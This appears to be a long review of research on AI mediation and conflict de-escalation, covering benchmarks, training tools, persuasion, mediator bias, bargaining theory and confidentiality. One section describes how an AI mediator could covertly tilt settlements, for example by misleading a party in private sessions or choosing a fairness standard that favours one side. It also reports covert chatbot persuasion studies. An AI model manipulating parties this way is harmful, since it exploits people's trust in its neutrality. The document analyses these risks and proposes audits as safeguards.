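|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei's progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Jonas's progress | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

The area between two turns is the average of their values times the gap between them, which is a quarter here. Mei's total is (0.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2) × 0.25 = 1.5. Jonas's is half that because he relapsed in the middle, although comparing only the first and last turns would give them equal scores.

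#### Wasserstein distance

AUC ignores changes too small to alter the likeliest stage. The second measure, the *signed Wasserstein-1 distance*, uses all the probabilities. Suppose the estimates for a speaker change like this:

| | Defense | Minimization | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| After | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Defense is still the most likely stage, so AUC shows no progress. The Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. Here 0.2 moves up one stage and 0.2 moves up two, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The score is positive because the average stage went up.

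The score's sign depends only on the average, so it can hide a mixed reaction. If a speaker goes from certain Minimization to a 40% chance of Defense and a 60% chance of Acceptance, the distance is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the score is +1. A speaker who went from certain Minimization to certain Acceptance would also score +1, but with no chance of having become more defensive.

Lee and colleagues also checked the measures against human judgment. People accepted 72.6% of a sample of the stage labels. Given two mediated versions of a dialogue, they picked the one with the better scores 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. AUC correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings when the question quoted the theory's definition of Acceptance, but at only 0.37 when the question was whether the mediator had helped the speakers understand each other. AUC therefore tracks the theory's idea of progress better than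 it tracks mutual understanding.

### Choosing the moment and the words

In the 158 test dialogues, the conflict began between turns 3 and 8. Six older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The paper's summary puts the models' accuracy below 33%, but its detailed results range from 11.3% for Phi-3.5-mini to 35.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six worse.

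Lee and colleagues trace these errors to the models' tendency to pick early turns regardless of what the speakers were saying. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose turn 3 in 82% of dialogues, although conflicts began about equally often at every turn in the range. For five of the six models, the chosen turns contained fewer phrases typical of conflict, such as "that's just wrong", than the other turns.

Stepping in early isn't necessarily bad mediation, however. Kelly and Omar had been disagreeing for several turns before the scripted conflict. Speakers made more progress after Gemma 2 9B intervened at the wrong moment (0.99) than at the right one (0.66). Lee and colleagues explain that an early intervention kept the script from triggering the conflict. The comparison is therefore unfair, and the benchmark can't show whether waiting for the conflict would have been wiser.

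The models also had to write the mediator's message at the correct turn. Without guidance, their average AUC ranged from 0.68 to 1.44, compared with 1.64 for the collection's own mediator messages. Adding guidance on the speaker's stage to the prompt raised the range slightly, to 0.74–1.54.

To find out why the unguided messages fell short, Lee and colleagues used *probes*, simple programs that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Just before three of the models began writing, probes could identify the speaker's stage about 95% of the time. After the message was written, accuracy peaked at 96% in the middle layers of the network but dropped to 83% in the last one. With guidance, it stayed at about 99%. They conclude that the models recognize the stage but lose that information as they write.

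The probes support only part of this explanation. Recognizing that someone is defensive is different from knowing what to say to them. The probes could still read the stage when the prompt contained guidance for it, which is unsurprising. Gemma 2 9B's internal activity still encoded the stage once the model had the guidance, but its messages didn't measurably improve.

#### What fine-tuning changed

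Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the other 1,503 dialogues. The last two columns below use only the dialogues in which a model chose the right moment both before and after training. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Right moment | Use of the recommended strategy (1–5) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% → 98.1% | 2.90 → 4.69 | 0.52 → 0.67* |
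| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% → 96.9% | 3.06 → 4.21 | 0.68 → 0.86* |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% → 91.8% | 2.47 → 2.76* | 0.43 → 0.49* |

Timing improved greatly for all three models. Another language model also judged the content of the two larger models' messages to be closer to the theory's advice. It is uncertain whether those messages also moved the speakers further, because each comparison had only 17 to 52 dialogues.

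The new skill carried over only partly. When the researchers trained the models without any dialogues involving China, Canada or Japan and then tested them on those dialogues, timing accuracy was 84% for Llama, 79% for Gemma and 39% for Phi. The two larger models' strategy ratings fell to about 2. Those two models kept their timing accuracy above 95% when the topic or the scenario texts were unfamiliar. But the same process generated all the test dialogues, and it marks conflicts with stock phrases such as "live and let live". The models may have learned to spot such cues, which real quarrels don't contain.

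### Rewording messages in a political argument

Some of the best evidence that a language model can improve a conversation between people comes from an early experiment, reported in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). In October 2022, it paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In half the pairs, GPT-3 helped one member by offering three rewordings of their message at every other turn. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to hold a different view, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original. Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions.

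The assistant mainly benefited the user's conversation partner. Partners who had at least one chance to receive a reworded message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats. Their willingness to respect political opponents was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats long enough for four suggestions. The people using the assistant didn't rate their conversations higher, though they also became more willing to respect opponents. Neither group's views on guns changed more than in ordinary chats, as the researchers had hoped.

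When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect. Only 44% of participants had completed a full-length chat, so the 6-point figure also depends on the rewordings not having affected who stayed. The ratings measure how people felt about messages that a model had partly written. In other research, people felt less heard once they learned that an empathic message came from AI, so telling partners about the assistant might reduce the benefit.

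### Practicing with a simulated opponent

A rewording assistant helps only while it is in use, whereas a rehearsal tool lets people practice on a model and then handle the real conflict themselves. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool, based on a theory that sorts what people say in a conflict into eight strategies. The three most important are *power* (threats), *rights* (appeals to rules) and *interests* (what each side needs).

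Plain GPT-4 was a poor opponent for practicing conflict resolution because it gave in too quickly, even when the user had done nothing to resolve the conflict. When Shaikh and colleagues had it score how close the conflict was to being resolved before each reply, it hardly ever softened. The approach worked once they had the model also choose a strategy and then write a message to fit it. Their practice tool also suggests other things the user could have said and shows how the opponent might have reacted.

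To test it, the researchers showed 40 people a short video about the theory and let half practice with the tool. Each person then had a ten-turn text argument with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in.

| Average per conversation | Video only | Video and Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Concrete proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |

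All four differences were statistically significant, but the gain in quiz scores on the theory, from 11.3 to 13.8 out of 20, was not. The differences in behaviour are better evidence than questionnaire answers would be, because they show that people changed what they did against a human opponent. Contrary to how they behaved, the Rehearsal group afterwards reported being more inclined to force their position on others than the video group did.

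But the opponent followed the same theory as the tool, retaliating against threats and yielding to repeated cooperation, and a real landlord or boss may not behave that way. The study also tested people straight after training. Its comparison group had no practice, so role-play with another student might have worked as well.

A much larger trial tested a related skill, comforting someone in distress. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people held three short conversations with a model playing someone with a problem, such as losing a job. Feedback from an AI coach raised scores for expressed empathy by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for two short videos and 1.26 for the coaching and videos together.

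A language model gave those scores, but Kumar and colleagues also asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. Their choices matched the model's scores 93% of the time when the scores differed by 10 points, 73% at 5 points and only 51% at 1 point. The coach's average effect was 2.9 points. The researchers say that an observer would notice an improvement of that size about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the choices implies about 58%. The trial also shows that self-assessment is a poor measure. In 87% of their reports on their own conversations, participants said they had shown understanding, but the model rated only 9% as having done so effectively.

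Evidence from professional training in health care is thinner. Alefragkis, Aloizou and Chougia (2026), in *A Large Language Model-Based Simulation Protocol Using ChatGPT*, describe a protocol for training intensive-care nurses facing distressed families, but report no trial. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed 25 students for five weeks and measured how useful they found the practice. *The effect of de-escalation simulation training on empowerment and confidence*, a randomized trial with human actors instead of AI, found that psychiatric nursing students became more confident about coping with aggression, though their confidence doesn't show what they would do with an aggressive patient.

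### When better conversations don't change what happens next

Researchers can measure later behavior in customer service, because companies record whether a customer comes back with the same complaint. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. Alibaba gave it to randomly chosen human agents on its shopping site Taobao. Customers gave the service higher ratings, but there was no significant change in how many returned with the same issue within three days. For the agents who had performed best before getting the assistant, ratings fell and more customers came back.

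*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 support agents, found that AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%. Customers also became more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. These two changes are closer to de-escalation than a satisfaction rating is, though they still cover only the conversation itself.

Alibaba then let an AI system handle some chats by itself while a human worker stood by. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these with similar chats that people handled from the start. The August 2024 experiment involved 647 workers. Ratings are on a five-point scale, repeat contacts are those within seven days, and the asterisk marks a change that fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

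| What happened | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Software called in the worker because the AI was stuck | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called in the worker because the customer was upset | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker took over unprompted | −0.52 | −3.2 points* |
| Nobody took over | −0.86 | No clear change |

Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so early, while the software detected frustration only late in the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that help came too late for the upset customers. This is a reason to doubt any benchmark that treats early intervention as a mistake. However, although the company assigned workers at random, the reasons for taking over were not random, so the upset customers may also have had harder problems.

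In those late takeovers, workers asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but their messages showed as much empathy as in other cases, so scoring the messages only for empathy would have missed the problem.

*Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a course taught by people, using body-camera footage to assess how officers behaved. Trained officers communicated better, but they didn't use force less often. The researchers recommend using such courses to improve officers' interpersonal skills and looking for other ways to reduce force.

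Other courses have had different results. The University of Cincinnati's *UC-led research first to show benefits of police de-escalation training* (2022) reports that a course in Louisville, Kentucky, significantly reduced the use of force in a randomized trial. In Tempe, Arizona, training improved officers' communication and the public's opinion of them without necessarily changing their use of force, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Effective Is Police De-Escalation Training?* Better communication may therefore help in some places, but measuring it is no substitute for counting violent incidents. The same caution applies to AI training tools for police. *DeEscalWild* (2026) provides dialogues from real encounters for building training simulators, but it doesn't include a trial with officers.

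### Reinforcement learning for social skill

Researchers also train models themselves to handle social situations, usually in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two characters with private goals talk to each other. A judge model scores how well each character achieves its goal. It can also score the effect on their relationship from −5 to 5, with negative scores meaning damage. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reproduces the instructions for this scoring.

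As in training for bargaining, rewarding only the final outcome gives every message the same credit, whether or not it helped. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) instead rewards each message separately on several dimensions. Its model scored 8.31 for achieving goals across the full set of situations and 7.17 on the hardest ones, significantly better than earlier methods.

Such gains might depend on which model serves as the training partner or the judge. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) tested both possibilities for a related training method. Its model kept its advantage with partners from other model families and when other models did the judging. On a second set of social situations, the model did better than it had before training and used fewer words. But the paper cautions that agreement among AI judges doesn't establish that people would agree. *SocialRL*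 (2026) tested four trained models against four different opponents, with AI judges scoring goals and relationships. One of its test sets, chosen for conflict and ambiguity, has only 14 scenarios.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that these skills carry over to new partners, as long as those partners are also models. The evidence is much weaker when humans are the judges. Success in SOTOPIA also isn't the same as de-escalation, since a character can achieve its goal by charming or outmaneuvering someone who was never angry.

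### What a convincing test would contain

Researchers can measure what happens inside a conversation reasonably well by counting threats and tracking anger and a speaker's stance. Human raters agree with these scores more often than chance, though far from always. Both people and models can learn to do better on these measures. None of the AI tools tested here has been shown to make a conflict less likely to flare up again weeks later.

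To test whether AI mediation prevents renewed conflict, a trial could randomly assign real disputes, such as complaints between neighbors, to an AI mediator, a trained human mediator or no mediator. A fourth group could receive bland messages from an AI, to check whether a pause in the argument is enough. Both parties would know who was mediating. The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as renewed conflict, for example another complaint or a broken agreement within three months, and have people who don't know the assignments check for it. They would also need to ask each side separately whether they felt pressured, because a lack of new complaints could mean that someone is afraid to complain again rather than satisfied.

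Such a trial would have to be large. In Wang's data, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact. If renewed conflict were equally common, a trial would need about 4,200 disputes per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 43% to 40%. Detecting a fall to 33% would take fewer than 400 per group, which a busy mediation service might manage.

Testing a training tool for people would require the same follow-up, plus opponents who don't behave as the theory predicts. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) suggests giving every trainee a comparable challenge by having one model steer AI partners so that the conversation calls for conflict resolution. The study tried this with 188 young adults. This approach would make the skill easier to measure, but researchers would still have to find out whether people who score well have fewer damaging conflicts at home or at work.

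## How a trusted mediator could tilt an agreement

Suppose the owner of the bicycle and her buyer each privately tell an AI mediator their limits. She would accept as little as 60, and he would pay up to 100. If the mediator proposes 65, she gains 5 and he gains 35. If it proposes 95, those gains are reversed. Either price leaves both people better off than no deal, so they have reason to accept it. The seller may even be grateful for 65, because her neighbor had offered only 60.

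People may also trust an AI mediator more than an opponent. In the public opinion study *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), some participants expected AI mediators to be neutral and to make fairer decisions than humans. It is also hard for people to tell when they have received a poor share, as the nearly equal fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest.

Mediators can learn a lot about both sides. In the jersey experiment, Hale and Gratch let the mediators see how each party had divided its points. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* estimated people's preferences more accurately than human mediators did. When a dispute has several issues, a mediator can also choose the standard of fairness that suits the side it favors. In one version of the jersey dispute, a mediator that favored the buyer could recommend a full refund and truthfully call it the Nash solution,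 although an 80% refund would have given both sides equal scores.

### Where a tilt could come from

A mediator may have learned an unintended bias in training. Its provider may also have an interest in the outcome, for example if an online shop pays for the service that handles its customers' complaints. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that companies building persuasive models could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't prevent this.

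Pressure to reach any deal can tilt an agreement even if the mediator has no favorite. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties agreed. A model trained on a similar reward might learn to press whichever party gives in more easily. Bergemann and colleagues describe a "deal-closing bias" in the negotiators they trained with reinforcement learning, though they didn't train mediators.

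A mediator could also change what a party is willing to accept. In a private session, it might tell the seller that used bicycles are selling slowly and that the buyer may withdraw his offer. If she lowers her limit to 50 as a result, a price of 55 will look like a gain to her. The buyer wouldn't hear the argument, so he couldn't correct it even if he wanted to.

### How persuasive models are

Hackenburg and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in text conversations about UK policies. On a 100-point scale, the models moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, and the researchers had paid them to prepare. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a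 neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage came largely from the amount of information they gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against AI. The listeners were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

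In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion that users hadn't asked for. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

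The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point change could be due to chance, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people because it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so.

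Neither study tests a mediator. Their persuaders talked to one person at a time about politics or a charity, whereas a mediator talks to two people who may have their own money at stake and may resist harder. But a mediator doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade them, because the whole conversation is about the dispute.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is a little closer to mediation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation. The topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests covert steering works better when the subject is certain to come up.

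A mediator's persuasion also needs to last only until both sides sign. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A settlement would still bind a party whose opinion had changed back.

Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than an ordinary one and were less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent to manipulation. That deterrent would be weak in mediation, where a tenant with a single dispute over a deposit may never use the service again, while a large landlord may use it every month.

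### Measured bias between two parties

No published experiment appears to measure whether an AI mediator's proposals favor one side in a live dispute. Hale and Gratch instructed their mediator to be neutral and warned that models may learn human biases, but they didn't test whether it favored one side. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models had to judge who was right.

*Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on short descriptions of disagreements between spouses about matters such as childcare and money. The researchers swapped the names so that men and women took each position equally often. All 13 models favored women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men. The study's scores imply that GPT-4o sided with the woman in about 60% of disagreements between a woman and a man, and that the figure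 ranged from about 55% to 82% across the models. These models are now old, and newer ones may have a different bias.

The quality of a party's arguments can also tilt a decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups, using models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the winners. The researchers assigned the sides at random, yet the stronger advocate won 58 to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to more than 90%.

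Suttle and Lillis point out that a good judge should be open to persuasion, so some of this influence may be legitimate. The effect of the parties' order is harder to defend. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials.

A mediator with the same weaknesses might favor whoever writes better, has the better AI agent or gives their account first. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because these judges had to choose a winner and a mediator can propose a compromise.

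### Parties who game the mediator

The parties can also tilt an agreement by lying to the mediator. If the bicycle's owner claims she needs 80 and the buyer honestly says 100, a mediator that splits the difference will propose 90 instead of 80. If the buyer also bluffs and says he can't pay more than 75, the mediator will find no zone of possible agreement, although one exists.

AI agents sometimes lie about their preferences too. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents reported which partners they preferred, and a fixed procedure matched them. Under one procedure that can reward lying, some agents lied and got better matches at others' expense. Under a more complicated procedure, lying often left the agents that lied worse off. Work on AI mediators doesn't always account for such lying. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), for example, leaves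 it to future research.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this problem under the following conditions:

- One seller and one buyer negotiate over a single item, and each wants the highest expected gain.
- Each knows what the item is worth to them but knows only the odds of what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent.
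- The possible values form continuous ranges that overlap, so a good deal may or may not exist.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider subsidizes the deal.

When these conditions hold and both sides act in their own interest, no procedure can ensure that the item sells whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does and never otherwise.

The result applies to AI mediators because any bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which both sides privately tell a coordinator what the item is worth to them. The coordinator works out how each side would have bargained and gives them the same outcome. Neither side gains by lying, because the coordinator already bluffs for them as well as they could themselves. But to keep both sides honest and make every worthwhile sale, the coordinator would have to pay out more than it takes in from the sales.

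#### Values spread evenly from 0 to 1

In the standard example, the item is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to each side. Both propose a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no sale. Each side's best strategy, given the other's, is to shade its price:

- seller's proposal = 2/3 × seller's value + 1/4
- buyer's proposal = 2/3 × buyer's value + 1/12

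| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller proposes | Buyer proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Sale at 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | No sale, losing a possible gain of 0.20 |

A sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure achieves higher average gains in this example.

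To work out how much is lost, let *d* be the buyer's value minus the seller's. Larger gaps are rarer, and the probability density of a positive gap is 1 − *d*. The average gain is the area under *d*(1 − *d*), counting only gaps large enough for a sale:

- every worthwhile sale: 1/6, or about 0.167
- only sales with a gap of at least 1/4: 9/64, or about 0.141

The best procedure therefore yields 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. It misses about 44% of worthwhile sales, but those are the sales with the smallest gains. Achieving the remaining 16% would require an average subsidy of at least 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as all the possible gains.

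The loss can be larger with other distributions of values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the possible gains, and that no procedure can guarantee more.

An intermediary that works for its own profit does more damage. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies brokers who buy from the seller at one price and sell to the buyer at a higher one. In the 0-to-1 example, the broker's most profitable strategy allows a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 1/2 more than the seller does. This halves the total gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of what remains. Most mediators charge a fee instead of trading, so this is an extreme case of a provider with an interest in the outcome.

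#### What a better mediator could change

A more capable model can't remove the limit while the conditions hold, because the obstacle is the parties' incentive to bluff, not a lack of skill. But it might be able to change the conditions. If it could verify the neighbor's offer of 60 and the shop's price of 100, the seller and buyer would have little left to bluff about. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists other exceptions, such as markets with many buyers and sellers, and some cases where a third party can cover a shortfall.

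People may also be more honest than the theorem assumes. The single-item model doesn't cover disputes over several issues, though parties in those disputes still have reason to misstate their priorities.

### Possible remedies

Giving each side its own model, separate from the mediator, would help most against pressure to settle. The bicycle owner's model could reject any price below 60 and question a claim that the market is slow. But it wouldn't have access to the fact that the buyer would pay 100, so it couldn't detect that a price of 65 gave the owner a small share of the gain.

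Additional models can also repeat the mediator's mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority votes among AI judges don't reliably improve accuracy, because the judges' errors aren't independent. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), which tests whether one model can audit another's judgments, finds that no single auditor is best for every kind of bias.

A published rule for proposals would leave less room for a hidden preference. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, analyzed one such rule:

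- price = *k* × buyer's bid + (1 − *k*) × seller's offer

If the bicycle's buyer reports 100 and the seller reports 60, a *k* of 1/2 gives a price of 80. A price of 65 would require a *k* of 1/8, and a price of 95 would require 7/8. A provider would find it hard to justify either value of *k* in public. The parties could check the calculation if the mediator revealed both reported figures after the deal.

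The rule doesn't stop the parties from bluffing, and Satterthwaite and Williams found that it is generally inefficient. In the 0-to-1 example, though, no procedure can beat a *k* of 1/2, so a more secretive mediator would have no advantage. Rules are harder to write for disputes over apologies and reviews, but a provider could still commit in advance to one standard of fairness, which would prevent the mediator from choosing whichever standard suited the side it favored.

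An auditor could detect learned bias or a provider's hidden instructions by running each dispute twice with the parties' roles swapped. If a shop gets 60% of the surplus as the seller and a customer gets 50% when given the same role, the mediator favors the shop. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) uses a similar method to test AI judges, changing facts that should not affect the ruling.

Running a dispute once in each of two versions proves little, because a model's answers vary. If chance alone typically changed the seller's share by 20 points between versions, an auditor would need about 125 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting an average tilt of 5 points. The auditor would also have to vary the order of the parties. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, even the strongest judges changed 12 to 15% of their verdicts when the order was reversed. The audit would also need to cover private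 sessions, since a mediator can lower a party's limit there before proposing anything.

Human review of single cases is a weak safeguard against a subtle tilt. A reviewer who sees a proposed price of 65 and two willing parties has no obvious reason to object. Reviewers could learn more by comparing the shares that different kinds of parties, such as companies and consumers, receive across many cases. Limiting the mediator to short messages would make its arguments easier to check, and Hackenburg's results suggest it would also make them less persuasive. Any of these checks would require someone to see what the parties told the mediator in confidence.

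## Confidentiality, responsibility and the rules for AI mediation

Parties tell a mediator things they would not tell each other. As Yang and Nyarko explain, both sides can gain when one reveals a priority or a limit, but only the side that reveals it risks losing by it. Both therefore keep quiet and miss agreements they would have preferred. Private sessions with a mediator help only if the mediator can keep what each side says confidential.

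A leak does the most harm before the parties have agreed on a price. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers could recommend the location that the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders did so before the auction, when the information could drive the price down, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards. Yang and Nyarko's GPT-4.1 mediator interviewed people only after they had made a deal, but most mediators need to hear secrets before then.

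### How a secret gets out

The simplest way for confidential information to leak is through the AI provider's records. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, a December 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, Kim warns that companies may feed case files and confidential settlement proposals into AI tools nobody has vetted. The provider may keep the data, and the company may accidentally waive attorney-client privilege, its right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court. Kim recommends agreeing on a protocol before the mediation, adding contract terms and carrying out audits. For an AI mediator, the contract should at least specify how long the provider stores the chats, who can read them and whether the provider trains models on them.

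A court can also demand records. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted evidence. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose contracts barred the company from keeping their data. The Uniform Mediation Act, which about a dozen US states have adopted, keeps much of what people say in mediation out of court, but it defines a mediator as an individual, so read literally it might not cover a session that an AI runs alone.

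*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for selling an invention. Each side's AI agent runs inside a sealed, tamper-proof computing environment, which releases the invention's details and the payment commitment together if the agents reach a deal. An AI mediator could run in the same kind of environment, so even its provider couldn't read the private sessions.

Even if the provider can't access what the parties disclose, the mediator can still pass one party's information to the other. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a shared agent may have more information than any of its users and must work out what it can reveal to whom. Yang and Nyarko reduced this risk by having one agent interview each party separately and another read both interviews and write the proposal. An interviewer that never receives the other side's answers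 can't reveal them under any questioning.

The proposal itself can still give a secret away. Suppose a mediator in the bicycle sale has promised to propose the midpoint between the two reservation prices, and it proposes 80. The owner knows that her own limit is 60, so she can work out the buyer's:

- buyer's limit = 2 × 80 − 60 = 100

If she is free to refuse, she can now hold out for 95. A published rule makes a biased proposal easier to detect, but also makes the other side's limit easier to calculate. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three US professional bodies adopted in 2005, forbid passing on information from a private session "directly or indirectly" without consent, and this proposal arguably does that.

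The mediator could make the buyer's limit harder to infer by adding a random amount between −5 and 5 to the midpoint. From a price of 80, the owner could then tell only that the buyer's limit was between 90 and 110, though the random amount would cost one side up to 5. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tested a similar idea on negotiating agents, whose offers and concessions can reveal a budget even when the number itself is encrypted. Randomizing the agents' behavior made an opponent's guesses about private limits 43 to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

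### Tests of whether models keep secrets

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models private facts about an employee, such as a health condition. A colleague then asked a work question, and a careless answer could reveal those facts. The model replied on the employee's behalf, either privately to that colleague or in a group chat. It had a note identifying who should not learn the sensitive facts. The table shows the share of replies that leaked them.

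| Model | Private reply | Group chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% |

A private reply more closely matches a mediator's private session, since the model must keep a secret from the one person it is talking to. The stronger models did much better on private replies, but each test covered only one reply. A mediator with a 2% chance of leaking a secret in each message, independently of the others, would have a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 20 messages.

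Clear instructions about confidentiality help reduce disclosure. *Trilemma* (2026) tested groups of five agents on a shared task, using seven open-weight models. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents tested disclosed personal information. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%. But a mediator can't just stay silent, because it has to use what it has heard to find a deal.

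Hints are harder to prevent than outright disclosures. In the negotiations that *MAGPIE* (2025) describes, agents leaked part of a secret more often than all of it. If a mediator tells the seller that "a quick sale might suit everyone", the seller may guess that the buyer has a deadline, even though the mediator never mentioned it.

Leak rates are also less exact than they look, because another model usually labels the leaks. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) compared the model judge from a different privacy benchmark with two human readers. The readers agreed on 115 items, and the judge disagreed with them on 27 of those.

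None of these tests involved a neutral mediator who had received confidential information from both sides. A suitable test would have one party question the mediator, read its proposal and then guess the other party's limit. Researchers could compare those guesses with guesses made after talking to a mediator that had never been told the limit. This would count hints and inferences as well as plain disclosures.

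### Who answers for a bad settlement

Suppose an AI mediator wrongly tells a tenant that her landlord may keep half of her $1,000 deposit. She accepts $500, although the law entitles her to the full deposit.

The tenant bears the loss first, because a signed settlement is usually a binding contract and she would have to persuade a court to set it aside. If she had a lawyer, the lawyer should have checked the claim and can't pass that duty to a chatbot. The mediation service chose the model, wrote its instructions and offered it to the public as a mediator. The developer may have supplied only a general-purpose model and known nothing about the dispute, but it would be more to blame if it had advertised the model for mediation or concealed a known fault.

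How a court would divide the blame depends on the country and the contracts. There is a good practical case for holding the service responsible, because it can test the mediator on many disputes and correct it, while the tenant sees only one dispute and the developer may not see any.

A stronger version of this idea would make the service a fiduciary, with a legal duty of loyalty to both parties. Yang and Nyarko cite the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who object that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Another scholar, Andrew Tuch, replies that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force when the mediator serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. The objection would regain that force if the landlord paid for the service.

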